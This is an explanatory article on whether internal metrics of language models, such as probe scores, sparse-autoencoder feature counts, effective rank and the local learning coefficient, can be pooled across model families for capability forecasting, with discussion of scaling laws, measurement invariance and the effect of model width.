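# Comparing measurements of internal representations across AI model families

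## Why forecasts combine many model families, and what the shared measure must satisfy

Researchers can measure a language model by scoring its answers, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They can also use internal metrics, which are numbers computed from the model's weights or from the values that arise inside it as it processes text.

People who forecast AI capability rely almost entirely on benchmarks. They collect scores for dozens of models from many developers, fit one statistical relation to all of them, and use it to predict how a stronger model will do on a harder task. Fitting one relation to several model families is called pooling, and it is possible because models can answer the same questions even if their internals have nothing in common.

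Internal metrics are not guaranteed to be comparable across model families. A score of 0.8 on some internal test, or a count of 30,000 internal features, might reflect one level of capability in one developer's models and a different level in another's. A forecast can extend to a family left out of the fit only if a given value means nearly the same thing there as in the families used for the fit.

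### What there is to measure inside a model

Before a language model processes text, a fixed rule called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Different tokenizers can split the same sentence in different places.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Width is the number of entries in the list, and depth is the number of layers. Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32. The architecture is the design of the calculation inside each layer. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed afterwards. Activations, which include hidden states, are computed anew for each text.

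The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers build tools to interpret them. The simplest is a probe. To make one, a researcher records the model's hidden states for sentences with known labels, such as true or false, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states alone. The classifier's accuracy on new sentences is the probe score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active units in a large dictionary. Researchers often read each unit, or latent, as a candidate feature, such as "this text is in French". SAE metrics include how closely the rebuilt state matches the original, the average number of latents active per token (L0), and how many latents ever activate. Other internal metrics need no second network. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension estimate, in different ways, how many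 independent directions the hidden states use, and the local learning coefficient estimates the complexity of the trained solution.

Researchers can use the same benchmark for every model, but they have to train a probe or an SAE separately for each one, on that model's own hidden states. A probe for hidden states of width 4,096 cannot take a state of width 2,048 as input.

A model family is a set of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Llama-2 has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (individual weights), and Pythia ranges from 70 million to 12 billion. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer and general design, but models from different families can differ in any respect.

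### The observational scaling law

Early forecasting work used one model family at a time. A developer trained several sizes of the same design, plotted error against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs) on logarithmic axes, and extended the nearly straight line that resulted. But open families rarely have more than three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable line.

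Putting all the model families on one compute axis does not help, because they get very different results from the same compute. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train and scores 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. The 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama took about 2.7 × 10²³ and scores 58%. These figures come from a table in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). To get round the problem, the paper uses existing models to look for a quantity other than compute to serve as the shared axis.

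Their proposal has three parts. The first relates benchmarks to a short list of underlying capabilities:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Here $B_{i,m}$ is the result of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, $S_m$ is the model's capability vector (a list of $K$ numbers, with $K = 3$ in most of the paper), and $\gamma_i$ holds the weights that benchmark $i$ puts on each capability. The second equation relates capability to compute $C_m$:

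$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

The subscript $f$ stands for the family. Each family has its own slope $\theta_f$, which is how much capability it gains when compute grows by a given factor, and its own offset $\nu_f$. The third equation goes from capability to the task that the forecaster cares about:

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

$E_m$ is the model's error on that downstream task, and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts it to log-odds, so a linear relationship between $S_m$ and the log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in the error itself. The weights $\beta$, the constant $\alpha$ and $\gamma_i$ have no subscript $f$ because only the step from compute to capability depends on the family.

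Ruan and colleagues checked the first two equations directly, using 77 base models (models before any tuning into assistants) from 21 families. They had scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a table's columns that capture most of its variation. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third gives more weight to programming. Within families that had a controlled training recipe and known compute, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9.

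The third equation makes the forecasts, and they tested it by extrapolation. They fitted it on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and used it to predict the other 30. On several tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at large scale, performance followed smooth curves that could be fitted from the weaker models alone. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. For tuned assistants, they held out the best performers on two benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks and accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models that scored more than ten percentage points lower. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models from eight families.

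That is good evidence, but it doesn't directly test whether the relation holds for unseen families. The main split is between weak and strong models, and most families have members on both sides. By the paper's compute figures, a few families, including Llama-3, Yi and CodeLlama, fall entirely on the strong side, so the test includes some unseen families, but the reported error averages over all 30 models. The 20 later models include many successors to families in the original fit, such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen2, and a few from new families, such as Jamba, a hybrid of two architectures. A held-out-family test, which fits the relation on some families and scores it on one left out, would have tested this directly.

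### What followed

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) kept that study's idea of a shared capability axis, but dropped compute from the formula and reduced the capability vector to a single number. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ becomes $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$, where $C_m$ now stands for the model's capability, $D_b$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. This is close to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

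The formula doesn't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so both have to be set by convention, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water for his. For example, adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a running version of the method maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for all models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the fit assumes nothing about who made a model or how much compute went into it.

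Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could predict anything beyond the benchmarks used to build it. They chose the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Using about 60% of the models with both numbers, they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the other 40%, the R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks improved the prediction, but the split was random, so models from the same developer could land on both sides of it.

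### What the shared measure must satisfy

These methods all rely on the condition expressed by the subscripts in the observational law. Two models with the same score must have the same forecast for the downstream task, whoever built them, though families may differ by any amount in the compute they need to reach that score. If the condition fails, the pooled curve averages families that behave differently, and a new family may fall well above or below it.

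Psychologists met this problem long ago, when they wanted to compare questionnaire results between countries or language groups. They call the property they need measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI systems with tests designed for humans, reproduces the definition that William Meredith gave in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $\xi$ is the underlying trait, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, among individuals with the same level of the trait, the distribution of scores is the same in every group. For AI models, the group is the model family, and a family effect is any part of a metric's value that comes from the family and not from capability.

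Meredith's condition concerns how scores depend on the trait, but a forecaster has to infer the trait from the score and then predict performance on the downstream task. This difference hardly matters when the measure is precise, but it can matter when the measure is noisy. Suppose a noisy metric satisfies the definition perfectly and gives the same middling value to two models, one from a family of mostly strong models and the other from a family of mostly weak ones. The model from the strong family is probably the stronger of the two, because a middling value in that family more often comes from a model that scored low by chance. Pooling families therefore requires low noise as well as invariance. A benchmark with thousands of questions has little of this noise, while a probe trained on a few hundred sentences probably has much more.

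Comparability also comes in degrees, and for a forecast three of them matter.

A measure has the **same ordering** across families if a higher value goes with more capability in every family. This is enough to rank models within a family, but not to make a numerical forecast for another family, because a step from 5 to 6 might be a large gain in one and a trivial gain in the other.

A measure can have the same units in every family up to a family offset, meaning that one unit corresponds to the same gain in capability everywhere but each family starts from its own baseline. Psychometricians call the equivalent property metric invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of how far a European social survey measures the same value in different countries, explains that metric invariance lets researchers compare regression coefficients between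 groups but leaves open whether the groups share a scale.

**Same absolute scale** means that units and baselines agree across families, which corresponds to scalar invariance. "Absolute" means only that the scale is common to all families, so its zero can still be a convention, as it is for the Epoch index.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a metric equals twice a model's capability plus 1 in family A, and twice its capability plus 4 in family B. A value of 7 then means a capability of 3 in family A and 1.5 in family B. Anyone who knows both baselines can correct for this. If the factor of 2 also holds in family C but the baseline is unknown, a forecaster can tell that a rise from 7 to 9 means one more unit of capability, but not what capability a value of 7 represents. To find out, they need at least one model from family C whose capability they know from another source.

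The observational law requires the strongest of the three conditions, because $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for all model families. In return, a forecaster can run the standard benchmarks on a model from a new family and make a prediction without estimating any more parameters.

### How well benchmarks meet the condition

Benchmarks only partly meet this requirement. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks across a set of 17, which is high enough to justify a shared scale but far from showing that one number captures everything the benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short.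 The same capability number therefore corresponds to different coding performance depending on the developer, which is a family effect.

A follow-up analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for structure in the variance that the main factor leaves unexplained. On this newer and more varied set of benchmarks, the first component explained about half of the variance, compared with nearly 80% in the 2024 study. The second component was only borderline significant, but the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. High scores on it went with strength at agent tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. This kind of family effect is fairly easy for a forecaster to handle, because specialisation can be given its own coordinate, as in the three-number version of Ruan and colleagues' method. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out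 that most work of this type assumes a single dimension. It instead tests which structure benchmark scores have, using a method from psychometrics, factor analysis with explicit competing hypotheses.

Contamination is a worse problem. If benchmark questions leak into one family's training data, its scores rise but its ability on downstream tasks does not, so the pooled curve overestimates its downstream performance. Ruan and colleagues list this among the factors their assumptions leave out.

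Scores also depend on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and controls what it retains between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories.

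The two headline numbers also differ in reasoning effort, so they are not quite directly comparable. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort.

A gap like that is very large on a capability scale. ARC-AGI-3 is not yet in the Epoch index, but Epoch's curve for an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark has a slope of 0.21 per index point, at which going from 62.7% to 98.6% would correspond to about 18 points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. People did compare scores across the two set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how 99.9% for Astra circulated next to 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a figure from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3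 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness understated Sol's performance.

Benchmark scores also depend on the harness, so it is unfair to treat them as a clean standard that internal metrics fail to meet. But evaluators can address the harness problem by running both models in the same harness, or by reporting both results with labels, as ARC Prize now does. Internal metrics have no equivalent remedy, because Pythia with Qwen's tokenizer and width would no longer be Pythia.

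### Two places for an internal metric

The cautious way to use an internal metric in such a forecast is to add it to the table of scores as another column beside the benchmarks and let the analysis determine its weight. Benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1, while a feature count can run to tens of thousands. Principal component analysis favours variables with high variance, so the raw count would dominate the result. The forecaster therefore has to choose whether to take the count's logarithm, divide it by width or standardise it, and each choice implies a claim about how the metric compares across families.

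A family effect in the new column does limited damage if the regression gives the column a small weight, since the benchmarks remain. A large weight is more dangerous. If a feature count mostly tracks width, it also partly identifies the family, and with only 77 models the regression can overfit to which families happened to do well on the downstream task. That improves the fit but worsens the prediction for a new family. The possible gain is also modest. Three components already account for about 97% of the variation in the standard benchmarks, so the column needs to improve forecasts for downstream tasks that those benchmarks predict badly.

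The ambitious option is to replace the capability vector $S_m$ in the third equation with a handful of internal metrics. These metrics don't depend on the model's answers, so a leaked exam question or a generous evaluation harness should affect them much less. But they need the same absolute scale in every family, with no benchmarks alongside to correct them.

If the metric has the same units across families except for an offset, the forecaster has to estimate that offset for each new family from at least one model with known downstream results. The metric may still be useful, but training compute is then an alternative, and within a family it already tracks the first capability component with an R² above 0.9. Compute needs both a slope and an offset for each family, so the metric could require one fewer data point per family. The metric would also work for a developer such as Mistral, which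 releases weights but for which Ruan and colleagues could list no compute figure.

For closed models, outside researchers may have benchmark scores but not hidden states. Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 in their agent test because OpenAI had published its benchmark scores, but only OpenAI has access to the model's hidden states.

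## What the mathematics says about width, feature counts and complexity

A forecaster can learn some of what they need to know about an internal metric from its definition alone. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. If a metric gives two such sets different values, it partly measures how a training run happened to arrange the weights, and its values can't be compared on one absolute scale across model families.

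Write the hidden states for $N$ tokens as a table with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width. Suppose someone multiplies every hidden state by an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $M$ and builds $M^{-1}$ into the weights of the next layer. The two matrices cancel and the model's answers stay the same, although every number in the table has changed. (Most language models normalise the hidden state between layers, which limits the matrices that cancel exactly.)

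A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, a uniform rescaling multiplies every value by the same number, and a general invertible linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Increasing a model's width instead adds columns to its representation matrix. In the simplest case these columns contain only zeros, but in a real wider model they contain new variation.

| Metric | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Invertible linear map | Extra columns of zeros |
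|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a weight penalty, labels not perfectly separable | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Probe with a penalty on squared weights | unchanged | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Effective rank | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Number of features that linear probes could read | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Active latents in an SAE with a fixed sparsity penalty | unchanged | changes | changes | unchanged |
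| Local learning coefficient | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

An "unchanged" entry is a minimum requirement for comparing model families. Qwen3 and Pythia differ by more than a rotation of coordinates, so a metric can be unchanged in every column of this table and still carry a family effect.

### Probes

A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state. If an invertible matrix $M$ transforms each $h$ into $Mh$, a probe on the transformed states with weights $(M^{-1})^{\top} w$ and the same $b$ makes the same predictions as the original. So the best unpenalised probe has the same score in either set of coordinates, provided the data determine a unique best probe.

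The number of weights in a linear probe grows with the width of the model it is applied to. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, probed an 8-layer model trained on 20 million move lists from the board game Othello. The model's input contains only moves, but a probe can read the board position from its hidden states. The board has 64 squares, and each is either empty or holds a piece of the current player or the opponent, so a linear probe needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Each direction has as many weights as the model is wide. The probe therefore has 98,304 weights at this model's width of 512, and would have 786,432 at a width of 4,096 to read the same board.

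The number of weights a probe needs also depends on its design. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has one set of vectors for squares, another for piece colours, and a map from the hidden state that combines them. It needs only 56,582 weights and also reaches about 99% accuracy. Most of those weights are in the map from the hidden state, which grows with width, so the same design would need about 429,000 weights at width 4,096.

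Extra weights matter because they let a probe fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this goes. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are $2^N$ ways to do it. Cover counted the labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) defines as every subset of up to $\min(d, N)$ points being linearly independent. If the points are not in general position, the count is lower.

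The proof adds one point at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the central step. Start with a separable labelling of the first $N$ points and add another. If some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If no such boundary exists, it gives rise to one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(N, d-1)$ of the old labellings split in two, and

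$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

When $N \le d$, the sum covers every term and $C(N,d) = 2^N$, so a probe can fit every labelling. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of them.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled sentences and wants to compare a model of width 2,048 with one of width 768. The wider model has more dimensions than there are sentences, so if the hidden states are in general position, a probe can fit any labelling, including one from coin flips. A perfect training score there is no evidence that the model represents the property. On the narrower model, a probe can fit only about $10^{-25}$ of the possible labellings, or fewer if the hidden states are not in general position. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the general result that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that a flat boundary separates a random labelling of more than $(2+\varepsilon)d$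 points falls exponentially with $d$.

The change between the two cases is abrupt. With 2,000 sentences, a probe can fit about four in a million random labellings at width 900, half of them at width 1,000, and nearly all of them at width 1,100. Models in one family often double in width from one size to the next, so for a fixed set of sentences, a smaller model can easily be below the threshold and the next size up above it.

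Width overstates this capacity if the hidden states don't use all of their dimensions. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's theorem still applies when the points lie in a subspace, with the subspace's dimension in place of $d$. If the 2,000 hidden states from the wider model all lay in a 700-dimensional subspace, its probe would have less freedom than a probe on all 768 dimensions of the narrower model. However, hidden states only come close to lying in such a subspace, and an unpenalised probe can use even tiny variation outside it.

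Testing on new sentences solves the worst problem, because a probe that has memorised coin flips will get about 50% on them, whatever the width. But the held-out score still depends on which boundary the fitting procedure chose, and Cover's counts indicate how much choice it had. A new sentence is ambiguous if boundaries that fit all the training labels can put it on either side. By the recursion, a new sentence is ambiguous for a fraction $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$ of the labellings that a probe can fit. With 2,000 training sentences, this fraction is about 62% at width 768 and 100% at width 2,048, where the training data alone never determine the answer for a new sentence.

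Regularization determines which fit is chosen, usually by adding a penalty on the squared weights so that smaller weights are favored. This generally reduces the advantage of width, but its effect depends on the scale of the hidden states. If one family's hidden states are twice as large as another's, weights half as large give the same predictions, and the penalty falls to a quarter. The same penalty setting is therefore weaker for the family with larger hidden states. Standardizing the hidden states, or tuning the penalty for each model on a separate set of sentences, is better than using one fixed setting.

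Researchers can also give each probe the same number of sentences per dimension. To match 2,000 sentences at width 768, the wider model would need about 5,300. This makes it equally easy for each probe to memorise its training data, but the wider model's probe now has more data, and any advantage from that affects its score. Reducing both models to 768 dimensions keeps the amount of data equal but discards a different part of each model's representations.

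With these precautions, a held-out probe score measures how accurately a particular procedure, with a particular amount of data, can read a property. Some of the difference between two families' scores may still come from how much data a probe needs at each width.

### Effective rank

Effective rank is computed from the singular values of a table of hidden states. Each singular value measures how far the data spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts the singular values above zero. In real data nearly all of them are above zero, so researchers use a count in which weak directions contribute less. Several formulas do this, and more than one is called "effective rank".

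The entropy version turns the singular values $\sigma_i$ into shares that add up to one, then takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \quad\text{or}\quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The squared version is the same as using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, because those eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values if the researcher has subtracted the mean. The participation ratio is another soft count:

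$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If $r$ directions have equal spread and the others have none, all three formulas give $r$. They disagree when the nonzero spreads are unequal. The table gives their results for singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, before and after adding 100 weak directions with a singular value of 0.1 each, which together hold about 4% of the variance.

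| Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With 100 weak directions | A work that calls it effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the singular values | 3.36 | 44.0 | *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) |
| Entropy of their squares | 2.28 | 3.21 | *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 1.93 | *Differential Functionalism* (2026) |

These works come from network science, brain imaging and the study of consciousness, but language model researchers draw on the same mathematics. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* mentions that its formula could use the squares of the singular values instead of the singular values themselves. A forecaster who collects "effective rank" from several papers may therefore combine numbers that differ by a factor of two for identical data, or by a factor of more than twenty if the data have a long tail of weak directions.

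The order in the table follows from the formulas. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to tables of benchmark scores, explains that this ratio can never exceed the result of the entropy formula on the same squared values, since it gives more weight to the dominant directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the entropy formula is more sensitive to the tail. Extra width is likely to show up in the tail, since a wider model has room for more weak directions. So the choice of formula determines how much width affects the metric.

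All three formulas depend only on the ratios between singular values, so rotation and uniform rescaling have no effect. A general linear map, however, can change those ratios almost arbitrarily. Multiplying the four directions in the example by 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1 makes all four singular values 1, and every formula then gives 4. If the next layer undoes the stretch, the model computes exactly what it did before. An effective rank therefore depends on the coordinates that training produced, and there is no particular reason to expect those coordinates to be comparable between two model families.

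These counts also cannot exceed the width or the number of tokens, whichever is smaller, so a model of width 768 can never match a value of 1,000 from a wider one. Dividing by width corrects for this if hidden states fill a constant fraction of the space. But if two models of widths 2,048 and 4,096 both use 50 directions, the division turns equal values into 2.4% and 1.2%. The formula does not determine which case applies.

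The sample introduces a further distortion. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, treat the measured table, with $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons, as a random sample from a much larger one whose participation ratio is $\gamma$. Under some assumptions about how uniform the table is, they show that the usual estimate behaves like this:

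$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Suppose the true value is 500 and a researcher uses 1,000 inputs. The formula gives about 232 for a model with 768 neurons per layer and about 308 for one with 4,096. Using more text doesn't close the gap, since with 100,000 inputs the estimates are about 302 and 444.

Chun and colleagues offer an estimator of dimensionality that corrects for the limited samples of both inputs and neurons, and they applied it to a large language model as well as to brain recordings. Whether it suits a comparison of model families depends on whether a model's neurons should be treated as a sample. Neurons recorded in a brain region come from a larger population that exists, but a researcher with a model's weights can see every neuron, so a larger population is only a modelling assumption. They also have a version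 that corrects for inputs alone, which they suggest for cases where one observes all the neurons. That version treats the effect of width as a real property of the model and leaves it in the result. The choice depends on whether one wants to know how many dimensions the model uses or how many an infinitely wide model of the same kind would use.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean from text embeddings before measuring their spread, because the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. Two groups measuring the same model would get very different values if only one of them subtracted the mean.

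Intrinsic dimension avoids some of these problems. A popular method, TwoNN, estimates it from the ratio of each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, so rescaling has no effect. A smooth invertible map doesn't change the true dimension, though it may distort the estimate. Chun and colleagues point out that such methods are often highly sensitive to noise. Intrinsic dimension also differs from effective rank. A long curve that winds through 50 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but may have an effective rank near 50.

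### Feature counts

Researchers who count features usually assume that a model represents each feature as a direction, and that a hidden state is the sum of the directions for the features present in the text. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. This is called superposition, and it is why the number of features isn't simply the model's width.

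Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs to hold $m$ features with at most $k$ active. Every feature must have a linear probe that reads its value to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of $k$ active features. They prove that

$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log m\right) \text{ is enough, and } d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary.}$$

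$O$ and $\Omega$ mean "at most" and "at least", up to constant factors that here depend on $\varepsilon$. The two bounds differ only by a factor of about $\log k$, so they nearly determine how the requirement grows.

The first bound comes from a simple construction. Give each feature a direction and use the same direction as its probe. When the probe for "this text is in French" reads a hidden state, every other active feature adds some interference, equal to its value times the overlap between the two directions. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can add at most $\varepsilon$. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the chance that two of them overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$ is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2)$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that a suitable set exists with

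$$m = \exp\!\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{4k^2}\right)$$

features.

For the second bound, Garg and colleagues put the overlaps between all probes and all feature directions into an $m \times m$ table. Its rank cannot exceed $d$, because the probes and feature directions have $d$ dimensions. By a known theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have high rank, so if $d$ is too small, every big enough subset of features must contain large overlaps. A result from graph theory then implies that many of these overlaps involve the same probe. Of the $2k$ features that interfere with that probe, at least $k$ shift its output the same way, so a text with those $k$ active breaks the error limit.

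The formula for $m$ shows why a feature count divided by width has no fixed meaning. With the error set at 0.5, width 4,096 and 4 features active at once, the construction fits about 8.9 million features, or some 2,200 per dimension. With 5 active, it fits about 28,000, or 7 per dimension. At width 2,048 with 4 active, it fits about 3,000, or 1.5 per dimension. Doubling the width squares the number of features, and going from 4 to 5 active features at width 4,096 cuts it by a factor of about 300. A layer with 7 features per dimension could therefore be near the construction's limit or far below it, depending on $k$.

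The theory suggests $k^2 \log m / d$ as a better measure of how full a layer is, but nobody can observe $k$ directly. L0, an SAE's average number of active latents, is an imperfect substitute because researchers control it during training, either through a sparsity penalty or by fixing the number of active latents.

The bounds also assume that decoding must work for every combination of active features, which is stricter than anything a model needs in practice. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only for success with high probability on any given set of active features, with random feature directions. Interference then partly cancels, because some of it is positive and some negative, and the requirement drops from order $k^2 \log m$ to order $k \log m$. Without noise, his explicit condition is

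$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For a million features with 20 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% failure chance, about 3,060 dimensions are enough. The construction that covers every combination would take about 88,000. So whether a model of width 4,096 has room for a million features depends on how reliably it has to read them, and that could easily vary between models.

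Neither result limits how many features a model could store for a decoder more elaborate than a linear probe. Classical results on sparse recovery show that non-linear decoding needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, even to recover every combination of $k$ active features. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't help much, and the encoder of a standard SAE has exactly that form. Vompa concludes that language models may hold features more densely than such SAEs can read. If so, an SAE counts at most the easily readable features, and the readable share could differ by architecture.

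In the theory, an invertible map of the hidden states makes no difference, because the probes can absorb it. It can change what an SAE learns, however, because SAE training balances squared reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. Doubling the scale of the hidden states quadruples the error from any feature the SAE leaves out, while a penalty on the size of the activations only doubles. With the same penalty setting, the SAE trained on the scaled-up hidden states will tend to use more latents. Stretching one direction has a similar effect on the features along it.

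Merging latents with nearly the same direction to clean up a feature count could turn thousands of distinct features into one. Garg and colleagues give an example that starts with a nearly perpendicular set of directions. They add one large shared vector to every feature direction and a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, but each probe still reads its own feature accurately. The problem goes away if both the feature directions and the probes have lengths close to 1.

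The opposite error is also possible, with many latents standing for one feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model an SAE as $N$ latents that training allocates among features to minimize total error. In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off, and one latent captures it completely. Error is then lowest when each of the $N$ most common features gets one latent. Even in this case, the feature count is a poor measure of the model, because it equals the dictionary size that the researcher chose.

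Some features have more than one dimension. A model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, each responsible for an arc, and then reduce the error further by using more latents for shorter arcs. Michaud and colleagues call such shapes feature manifolds. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the error on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

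$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so the manifold took about 97 million latents.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether real SAEs behave like this. Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may be minor if real features look like that. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ between model families. The same number of active latents would then correspond to different numbers of features, and the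 error would grow with dictionary size.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It measures how precisely the weights of a trained network have to be set. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Start at a trained solution $w^*$, a point where no nearby weights have lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume follows

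$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Halving the tolerance costs $\lambda$ more bits of precision in specifying the weights.

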